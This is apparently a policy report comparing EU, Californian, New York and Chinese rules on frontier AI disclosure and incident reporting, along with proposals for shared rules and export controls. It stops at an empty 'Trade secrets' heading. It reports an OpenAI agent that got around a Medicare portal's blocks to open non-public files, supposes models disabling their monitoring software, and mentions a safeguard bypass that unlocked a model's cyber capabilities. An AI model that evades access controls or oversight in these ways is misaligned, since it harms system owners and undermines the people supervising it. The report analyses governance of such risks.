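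The piece offers examples rather than a systematic comparison, and some of them show less overlap than it suggests. It describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as requiring tests for extreme risks before release, but no developer has to follow the laboratory's framework. It lists theft of model weights among the incidents reportable under SB 53, but doesn't mention that the theft is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. It says nobody disputes the four risks, although the American state laws leave out manipulation. Its proposed threshold would also exclude Model B and most of the models the EU now covers, so adopting it would greatly narrow the EU's rules.

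### Same words, different duties

The rules share the word "framework" but use it differently. In Europe and California it means a developer's own document, while China's AI Safety Governance Framework is official guidance that doesn't require developers to write one. Zhang and colleagues describe an emerging global convergence around developers' frameworks, but their evidence from China consists largely of official guidance and voluntary pledges. Their main recommendation is that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory.

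Tests for chemical weapons differ in a similar way. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that Biden's order focused on added risk, meaning how much easier AI makes it to build a weapon compared with using the internet. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it classified the topic as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could do well on a content test by refusing direct questions about poisons, but an evaluator following the American approach would also want to know whether a novice could get the same help in small, harmless-looking steps.

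Even within the EU, "serious incident" can refer to two different reporting duties. The law firm Freshfields compares SB 53 with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents and finds that both allow up to 15 days. But that AI Act duty covers high-risk AI systems, and the reports go to national authorities. The Code uses the same term for incidents involving systemic-risk models, which developers report to the AI Office, with shorter deadlines for some harms. The deadline for a crippled power grid is two days, so a developer that relied on the 15-day figure could report it 13 days late.

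China also has an incident scheme designed for generative AI, but it is only guidance. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260's emergency response guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The guidelines are closer to the Code than the binding network rules are. The CAC could build a reporting duty on these categories.

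Companies can also sign the same promise and then disclose very different amounts. Twenty companies, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the 2024 Seoul AI summit and promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese developers has published one. Eight of the 20 signatories have broken this promise, so the Chinese companies are not unusual.

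### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the site had blocked the agent but that the agent "found a way around those blocks" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The portal held aggregated figures rather than individual claims or medical histories, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent accessed patient records.

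Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June, Australian time, and shows that OpenAI had an internal record of it by 12 August. OpenAI e-mailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

The Code comes closest to requiring a report. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and breaking into a government website could count as one. If OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, its report would have been due no later than 17 August. OpenAI could argue that access to aggregated statistics wasn't serious, or that the AI Act doesn't cover harm in Australia. If the agent was running on an unreleased model, the company could also dispute whether the Act applied yet.

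California's 15-day reporting period probably never began. The breach caused no deaths, injuries or large-scale damage, and the public accounts describe an agent bypassing the portal's controls, not deceiving OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, the 15 days would have run from OpenAI's discovery of it, giving a deadline of 27 August on the same assumption.

New York's law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its 72-hour deadline would have applied only if the breach counted as a reportable incident, which is doubtful if New York follows California's approach. China's binding incident rules apply to whoever operates the affected network. If the agent had broken into a similar Chinese portal, any duty to report would have fallen on the agency running it, and a leak of aggregated statistics might have been too minor to trigger that duty.

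Shorter deadlines would have done little about the first part of the delay, because a deadline that runs from awareness wouldn't have started until OpenAI discovered the breach, which may have taken up to 54 days. Better monitoring by OpenAI or the government could have shortened that time. Albanese said the investigation would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

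Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. It would have gone to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento, and SB 53 doesn't provide for sharing reports with foreign governments. Shared rules that copied the existing duties would have the same gap unless they also required someone to notify the country where the harm occurred.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against unauthorised access to computers. Those laws apply wherever the victim is and however much compute was used to train the model. But prosecutors can only use them once they know about an intrusion, and in this case Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it.

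### One document for California and Europe

Some companies already write one document for more than one regime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, refers to both SB 53 and the Code. It is the framework that California law requires, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a separate framework under the Code. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU.

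OpenAI made the document fit both regimes largely by combining their definitions. Its definition of loss of control starts, like the Code's, with people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. It then adds California's list of acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Its general definition of systemic risk includes California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, which California doesn't require. OpenAI also uses a single report for each model, called a "Safety and Security Model Report" in Europe and a "Transparency Report" in California.

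The combined document is less complete where the Code requires more than California does. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, for CBRN weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The Code requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which is enough for California. According to CSIS, a company can skip outside evaluators under the Code only if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find suitable experts. The full version for the AI Office may deal with both points, but the public can't check whether it does.

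Using one document for several regimes also doesn't make their procedures the same. OpenAI limits its six-monthly reviews of model reports to models covered by the AI Act. It promises to report incidents to the appropriate authorities within the applicable deadlines, so its staff still have to work out what each regime counts as an incident. CSIS found that most of the texts require developers to keep compliance documents for five years beyond a model's life, while the AI Act requires ten.

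Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and says it serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers harmful manipulation, which suggests that Anthropic had the Code in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI also still keep their older voluntary policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework. Because SB 53 makes a published framework binding, a company could try to keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where they would be harder to enforce.

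Writing a joint document is fairly easy for these companies because much of the Code resembles what they were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The paper did not assess compliance. A relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires, but a company that has already described its tests and safeguards has much less left to write.

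For the Chinese filing, the CAC asks for blocked keywords, test questions and instructions to data labellers, none of which appears in OpenAI's framework. The developer of Model B would therefore need one set of papers about content for the CAC and another about severe risks for the AI Office. Some Chinese companies may already have material for the second set. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities without publishing the results. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations.

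## Who has proposed shared rules, and what would they contain?

Two of seven leading proposals for shared rules on frontier AI draw on the Code, but none would have the United States or China adopt the Code itself. Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, wants other governments to borrow parts of it, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a precedent for rules that China could write. The other five proposals start from technical standards, company commitments or talks between governments. Rules that only resembled the Code could still leave companies facing different thresholds, deadlines and definitions, as they already do in California and Europe.

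The proposals also differ in how rules would spread. Companies may follow a rule to keep selling in a large market, legislators elsewhere may copy it, standards bodies may write it into a technical standard, or governments may negotiate it.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules often spread beyond Europe without any agreement to adopt them, which is known as the Brussels effect. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Other governments may also copy the rules, sometimes with support from companies that already comply and want their rivals to bear the same costs.

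In his August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos said that company representatives gave the Code a much higher priority than voluntary promises like the Seoul commitments, because they care about regulation and usually want to sell in Europe. He expected the Code to improve the best companies more than the worst, because careful companies would develop better methods that others could adopt, while the least careful would do as little as they could get away with. He doubted that the EU alone could make the least careful companies manage risk properly, but thought this might change if other major countries began to enforce the Code too.

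His proposals for other governments were fairly modest. He suggested that they copy the Code's requirement for random samples of test inputs and outputs, and try to get the same incident reports. He also suggested that they fill two gaps by adding whistleblower protections, which were in the first three drafts of the Code but not the last, and more specific rules on what companies must publish. California did some of both when it passed SB 53 a month later.

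The Brussels effect is weaker for disclosure than for product safety. If a carmaker fits better brakes to meet EU rules and sells the same car in Ohio, drivers there are safer too. Users in Ohio may also benefit from the extra testing behind an AI model report, but the report itself stays with the EU's AI Office, so American and Chinese authorities learn nothing from it unless the company or the Commission shares it.

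Companies can also try to stay out of the European market. According to Campos, Meta had added a notice to a model's download page telling people not to deploy the model in the EU, but he expected the AI Office not to accept this as a way to comply. A Chinese developer with few European customers would have even less reason to follow the Code.

### A Chinese version of the safety framework

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to copy the idea of a safety framework and fit it into the existing filing system. They frame their case in terms of Chinese emergency law, which divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They place safety frameworks under prevention and tests for dangerous capabilities under monitoring, much as China monitors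 seismic activity for early warning of earthquakes.

Under the proposal, the documents a provider files would also include a framework that names several dangerous capabilities the current model hasn't reached and the safeguards planned for each. The security assessment would also include tests for catastrophic risks, possibly the suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed. A provider would need both the framework and the tests to register its model. This would be stricter than the Code in one respect, because the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model report before launch.

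TC260 could make these changes through a new standard, or the government could include them in its planned AI law, which Zhang and colleagues think would be a firmer basis. They leave open whether developers or regulators should set the thresholds. The plan combines self-auditing with government oversight, and they acknowledge that companies might under-report and officials might impose rigid rules.

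If the new duties applied only to services that already have to file, they would not cover models that companies use internally. The results would also go to the CAC, so a foreign regulator would have no more access to them than it has to today's filings. But the CAC would at least hold evidence on the dangers the Code covers, which it would need before it could exchange any.

### Standards, and who should write them

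A technical standard is normally voluntary, but it can become binding if a law refers to it. The AI Act gives legal weight to harmonised standards, SB 53 requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate international standards, and Chinese filings already follow TC260 standards. A common method for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons could therefore enter the rules of all three jurisdictions without a treaty.

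*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government institutes which test AI models help write international AI standards. It rates three possible memberships on how quickly they could write and revise standards (responsiveness), how widely others would accept the results (legitimacy), and how much technical knowledge they would have. The ratings are the paper's own judgements.

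| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| Members of the AI committee run by the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary, technical interfaces |

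These groups could work in parallel. The paper predicts that other countries will copy standards from respected institutes, and calls this "the AISI effect", after the Brussels effect. The main obstacle to a group that includes both the United States and China is American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. China might also refuse to join a forum made up mostly of US allies, so the paper suggests that the American institute could work bilaterally with a Chinese counterpart. China had no formal counterpart in 2024, but CnAISDA now fills that role.

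The ratings suggest that governments should try to agree with China on incident reporting before thresholds. Thresholds depend on how much risk a government will tolerate, but governments can agree on what an incident report should contain without agreeing on how much risk to accept. Howell and Ifayemi would start with thresholds, but a common incident report could cover any model that caused serious harm, whatever its training compute.

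### OpenAI's US-led body

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global AI governance body with China as a member (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists the body's likely tasks as writing safety benchmarks, sharing information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. The article doesn't describe any power to enforce decisions.

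In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and analyse models' capabilities and risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). As an incentive, it would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of the bodies it could be based on. Two weeks later, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described state laws as a step towards a national standard and then a US-led global framework. If that happened, the global disclosure rules would probably look more like SB 53 than the Code.

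Washington seems unwilling to offer China this incentive. In July, the US government was still restricting Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, to approved American users. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think Chinese access to the latest US models shouldn't be on the agenda for talks, and quote an analyst who calls such access "politically radioactive". Without access to the technology, Beijing would have little reason to join a body led by its rival, especially as China has launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

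### Embedded evaluators and Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in September to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. His company had supported disclosure laws such as SB 53, but according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he had already concluded by the summer that transparency was no longer enough. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

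- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators matter most for disclosure. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei wrote that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Code promises independent evaluators free access, but only after a model's launch. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during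 testing before launch, when an evaluator inside the company might have noticed them.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Those supervisors work for the state, whereas a company that voluntarily invites evaluators from METR could later stop inviting them, so he wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory. For a common regime, governments would also have to decide who receives the findings. If evaluators reported only to the company and its home regulator, EU regulators would know no more about an American model than they do now.

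Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed five principles for legislation. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators would produce evidence about models, while speed limits on self-improving AI and a slower pace at the frontier would restrict what companies can build. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets the five principles as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws.

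Coordination between companies may conflict with competition law, and Amodei says some forms of it would need government support. Global coordination is harder still, because he wants talks with China while the United States keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and Trump also rejected calls for the government to slow AI down (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Kendra Schaefer, an analyst, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing would refuse any deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten China's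 trade.

These objections apply mainly to slowing AI development. A disclosure rule wouldn't lock anyone into their current position in the AI race, so Beijing could accept one without accepting Amodei's plan.

### Two agendas for talks between Washington and Beijing

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, propose the least formal arrangement. American and Chinese experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or weapons, but neither side would promise anything in return for the other's actions. They call these discussions "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The talks would not cover export controls or limits on open-source models, and any wider forum that grew out of them would have no regulatory role.

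One proposal is for the United States to send both senior officials and specialists to talks with China. At a meeting in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September summit, asks for more. It proposed five results:

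- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI;
- a working group on slowing development;
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public;
- a statement by both presidents.

The September agreement on a channel for AI incidents was close to the red phone the think tank had proposed. The think tank also wanted American officials to brief China on the Hugging Face attack and take questions, which would have been a substantial disclosure. Publishing safety research would require even less from Beijing. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from publishing alone, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their widely downloaded models safer.

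The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to distinguish such threats from technological competition. CCTV also argued that before asking China to disclose risks, Washington should investigate its own companies, publish its rules for them and subject them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers these demands mostly met, which seems generous, since it also says the administration's framework for reviewing models is still secret, and the audits that Illinois requires don't begin until January 2028.

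Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further than either agenda. They propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and verify that members complied. The table lists what each of the seven proposals would need.

| Proposal | Reason to comply | What Washington would do | What Beijing would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos in *The EU Code of Practice* | Access to the EU market, fines | Copy useful parts of the Code | Copy useful parts of the Code |
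| Zhang and colleagues | Developers can't launch without registration | Nothing | Add frameworks and severe-risk tests to the filing |
| *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* | None, unless a law cites the standard | Give its testing centre a larger role in standards; accept Chinese participation | Send technical experts to the group |
| OpenAI's US-led body | Access to technology | Share technology with members, including China | Accept American leadership |
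| Amodei | Company commitments, later law | Require embedded evaluators; negotiate with China | Accept verification while chip controls continue |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Each side's own interest | Send officials and experts; keep access to models off the agenda | Send experts; keep trade disputes out |
| Center for American Progress | Each side's fear of losing control of AI | Explain the Hugging Face attack; discuss slowing down | Help define a genuine threat; publish safety research |

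### Why make the rules the same?

The most obvious benefit of shared rules is less duplicated work. A developer that reports one incident to several authorities has to check several definitions and deadlines while still trying to contain the damage. But companies with billions in revenue can afford compliance staff, and some already reuse one framework in California and Europe. Regulators may save more work than companies, because a small team like the AI Office's could rely on another authority's tests instead of repeating them.

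Shared rules would also reduce the advantage of working under weak ones. The United States and China each cite the other's behaviour as a reason for caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause AI development because China wouldn't, and CCTV wanted proof that American rules bind American companies. For disclosure alone, the advantage is probably small, since writing a report costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The advantage is larger when a report can delay a launch or reveal something rivals could use.

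The best argument for common rules is that they would make evidence comparable. Suppose regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing each receive two reports of models disabling their monitoring software. Each might treat its two as unrelated accidents, while someone who saw all six might find that the same training method caused them. Campos makes a similar point about aviation, where incident reports revealed that human error caused more failures than mechanical faults did. Regulators could pool reports in this way only if they recorded the same facts about each incident and used compatible definitions.

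### Why keep them different?

Different rules let governments find out what works. New York will soon have a 72-hour deadline, Illinois will require audits, and the EU asks for random samples of test results. If all three had agreed on one law in 2025, nobody would be trying most of these ideas. A common minimum would leave room for such experiments, as long as governments could still ask for more. But the results would be hard to compare if each government defined an incident differently, so this argument also supports some harmonisation.

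Negotiators may also settle for whatever the least willing government accepts. Campos mentioned that some of the Code's chairs had publicly suggested raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would match the American state laws and give the AI Office fewer models to supervise. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the models now above the EU threshold, including the hypothetical Model B. The Commission would then have to designate any of these models it still wanted to cover. Lowering the American thresholds to the EU's level would avoid this, but American legislators would have to cover many more models.

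Governments also risk settling the rules too early. ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years, though a committee can start sooner. A standard written in February 2025, when the first model passed California's threshold, might not come up for routine revision until 2030. The Code partly addresses this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, a term Campos expects the AI Office to redefine from time to time. An international agreement could do the same, but its members would need to trust whoever updated the definition.

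These risks are greatest for thresholds and for decisions about acceptable risk, and smallest for the basic contents of an incident report. A shared form that records the time, the model, the harm and the suspected cause would be easy to revise and wouldn't stop any government from asking for more.

### Starting with middle powers

The EU could also start building shared rules without the United States or China, working with middle powers such as Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. All six signed the Seoul Declaration, so this would be the like-minded group from the standards paper, minus the United States. The EU wouldn't have to wait for the United States and China to agree, which may take a long time. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, saw the two countries moving further apart.

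A larger group would also help with Campos's worry that the EU alone can't restrain the worst companies. A developer might give up its EU customers to avoid a rule, but it would be much less willing to give up those in London, Tokyo and Seoul as well. Members could also agree to warn each other about incidents. A report to the AI Office about the Medicare portal could then have been passed on to Australia, if the Commission's confidentiality rules allowed it.

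The weakness of this approach is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The group could demand information from companies that sell to its members, but it would have little power over a model that a company used only at home. Members that depend on American models might also hesitate to impose duties that the US government opposed. The standards paper warns that China could reject rules from such a group as illegitimate. To address this, the paper proposes submitting the finished standards to the ISO and IEC committee, which is slower but gives American and Chinese experts a chance to revise them.

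## Do rivalry and secrecy rule out shared disclosure?

Rivalry and secrecy rule out some kinds of disclosure but barely affect others. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors examine model weights, and export law could also stop companies from sending detailed technical reports abroad. Published safety frameworks and short incident notices face far fewer legal barriers. For incident notices, the bigger problem is that companies may expect foreign governments to use the information against them.

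### Chips, distillation and DeepSeek

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the new rule, which applies worldwide, requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

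That limit is low for frontier training. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so 12 million units is roughly 760 chips. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need nearly two years to train Model B, the hypothetical Chinese model from earlier, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

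Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to use the annual defence bill to tighten chip controls. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

The two governments also accuse each other's companies of copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic had said in February that it traced more than 3.4 million interactions with its models to Moonshot, but Fable 5 came out in June,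 so that figure isn't evidence that Moonshot distilled it. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*).

In October the Department of Homeland Security made public an order signed in July that requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside tools built on its models. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department's reasons include the Chinese state's access to data held by companies, and outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iOS app. This complicates incident reporting, because a Chinese developer that told an American authority about a security flaw might be providing grounds for another ban.

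The best argument for sharing risk reports despite rivalry is that they are of little use to a competitor. At the Code's minimum of five samples per evaluation, a company that ran 100 evaluations would disclose 500 samples, while Anthropic counted millions of interactions in the campaign it attributed to Moonshot. Nobody could copy a frontier model from 500 samples, though details of its training methods could help a competitor.

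Commercial ties have also survived the dispute. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing cooperation, points out that Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud service. Amazon announced the same for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October, the month the DeepSeek order became public. A developer that wants foreign customers has a reason to meet foreign disclosure rules, whatever its own government thinks of the governments that set them.

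Strategic competition therefore mainly blocks inspection. It also discourages incident notices between the United States and China, unless each government promises not to use them to justify sanctions or bans. It hardly affects public frameworks, which many companies already publish.

### When Washington cut off foreign users

The US government has also treated access to a model as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American staff. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

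Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the order came after a US company warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The method gave access to the models' full cyber capabilities, including the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to DW, although Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American users into July.

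The order's legal basis was weak. The law firm says that three of the department's own opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department didn't have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order's text.

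The order lasted 18 days, but it showed how American restrictions could obstruct European inspections. Because European officials are foreign persons, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let the AI Office test Fable 5 that month. The Commission can legally demand access to a model's weights, but if an American order banned the company from granting it, the company would have to break one law or the other.

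Export controls threaten reports less than they threaten access, but reports aren't entirely safe. American export law defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. On a broad reading, that could cover the parts of a model report that explain how a company trained a controlled model. The parts on how the model's safeguards fail would also be sensitive, since a warning about failing safeguards apparently led to the June order. These are inferences, because the department hasn't said how it would treat such a report. The Code lets companies leave out anything that national security law requires them to redact, so broader American controls will reduce what EU regulators see.

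The department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that worry it and list them in an existing category for newly controlled items. Companies would then know which models needed care before they wrote a report.

### What China's draft list covers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

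- **Compute:** at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute.
- **Size:** at least 2 trillion parameters in total.
- **Rank:** a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The compute test uses the same threshold as California's law, and the commerce ministry said it had looked at international practice. No Chinese model released by 20 October seems to have reached that threshold, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The size test matters more for now because four Chinese models meet it, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model.

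The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings differ. Under this test, a model could also need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest, even though other countries would most like to learn about the methods behind such models.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Developers would need a licence to export these models, and could not export models trained on the stricter category of "core data". *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes an exception for models with no more than 0.1% important data, if they meet further conditions.

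What matters next is how the technology leaves China. The ministries would control the transfer of a model much more tightly than its use:

| What a developer provides abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a restricted model through an API (a connection for other software), website or app | No licence |
| A lightweight version on a user's own device | No licence |
| Weights for a foreign customer to run | Licence |
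| The developer's own copy of the model on servers it owns abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | No licence |
| Restricted technology for open-source projects or work on international standards | Licence, possibly automatic |

An automatic licence would let the export go ahead once the developer had registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. So Beijing isn't proposing to end open releases. But a first release on this scale would need more paperwork than copying a model that is already public. ChinaTalk thinks the exemption for public models gives companies a reason to publish before the list is final.

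Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), written five days later, describes the scope of the controls as unsettled, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. However, since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control of it. The commerce ministry can extend this requirement to other situations.

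### Could a model report be an export?

Suppose the Chinese developer of Model B serves European customers through an API from computers in China. The model has 2.5 trillion parameters, so it would meet the size test, but the developer wouldn't need an export licence for the service. The AI Office would still expect documents about the model, and these could need a licence.

Whether the controls would cover reports to regulators is a matter of inference, because the commerce ministry's explanation deals with commercial uses of models and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis doesn't discuss such reports. The firm does say that core technology includes architecture design and methods for improving training, as well as weights and source code, and that a company offering a model through an API must still assess any controlled technical documents it supplies with the service. It would be hard to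 argue that the same documents stop being controlled because the recipient is a regulator.

On that reading, the answer depends on how detailed the disclosure is. A competitor would learn very little from Model B's parameter counts. Test scores, risk estimates and a list of safeguards don't show how to build a model either. A full account of how the developer designed and trained the model might count as controlled technology, and the AI Act's technical documentation includes information on both. A safety framework is the least likely to cause trouble, because it describes a company's procedures and the developer could publish it.

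Inspection would be much harder to reconcile with the list. If the Commission asked for a copy of Model B's weights to test in Brussels, the draft's export restrictions would apply. European officials could instead test the model through an API, which wouldn't need an export licence under the draft, but they would learn less.

China can also block disclosure under a regulation that took effect on 7 April 2026, which lets the government declare a foreign authority's demands an improper use of jurisdiction. The Ministry of Justice did this on 15 May over an EU subsidy investigation into the security equipment maker Nuctech, according to *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026). In a statement, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused the EU of abusing its subsidy rules to suppress Chinese companies.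 A second finding followed in August over the online retailer JD.com, and the law firm CMS quotes an announcement that no organisation or individual may implement or assist in the foreign measure.

Neither case concerned AI, but Beijing could respond in the same way if the AI Office demanded records held in China. It might have less reason to object to a standard report that every provider must submit, because it wouldn't single out a Chinese company. That would be a reason to prefer routine reports to investigations, and both governments could state that preference in advance.

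The draft's exception for standards may be its most useful part for a common regime. If a Chinese institute and a European one developed a shared test for loss of control through an international standards body, the Chinese side might get an automatic licence for any restricted technology it had to share. Beijing could also create an exception for safety reports to foreign regulators, limited to test results, safeguards and incidents, either in the final list or in a separate ministry announcement.

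### Trade secrets

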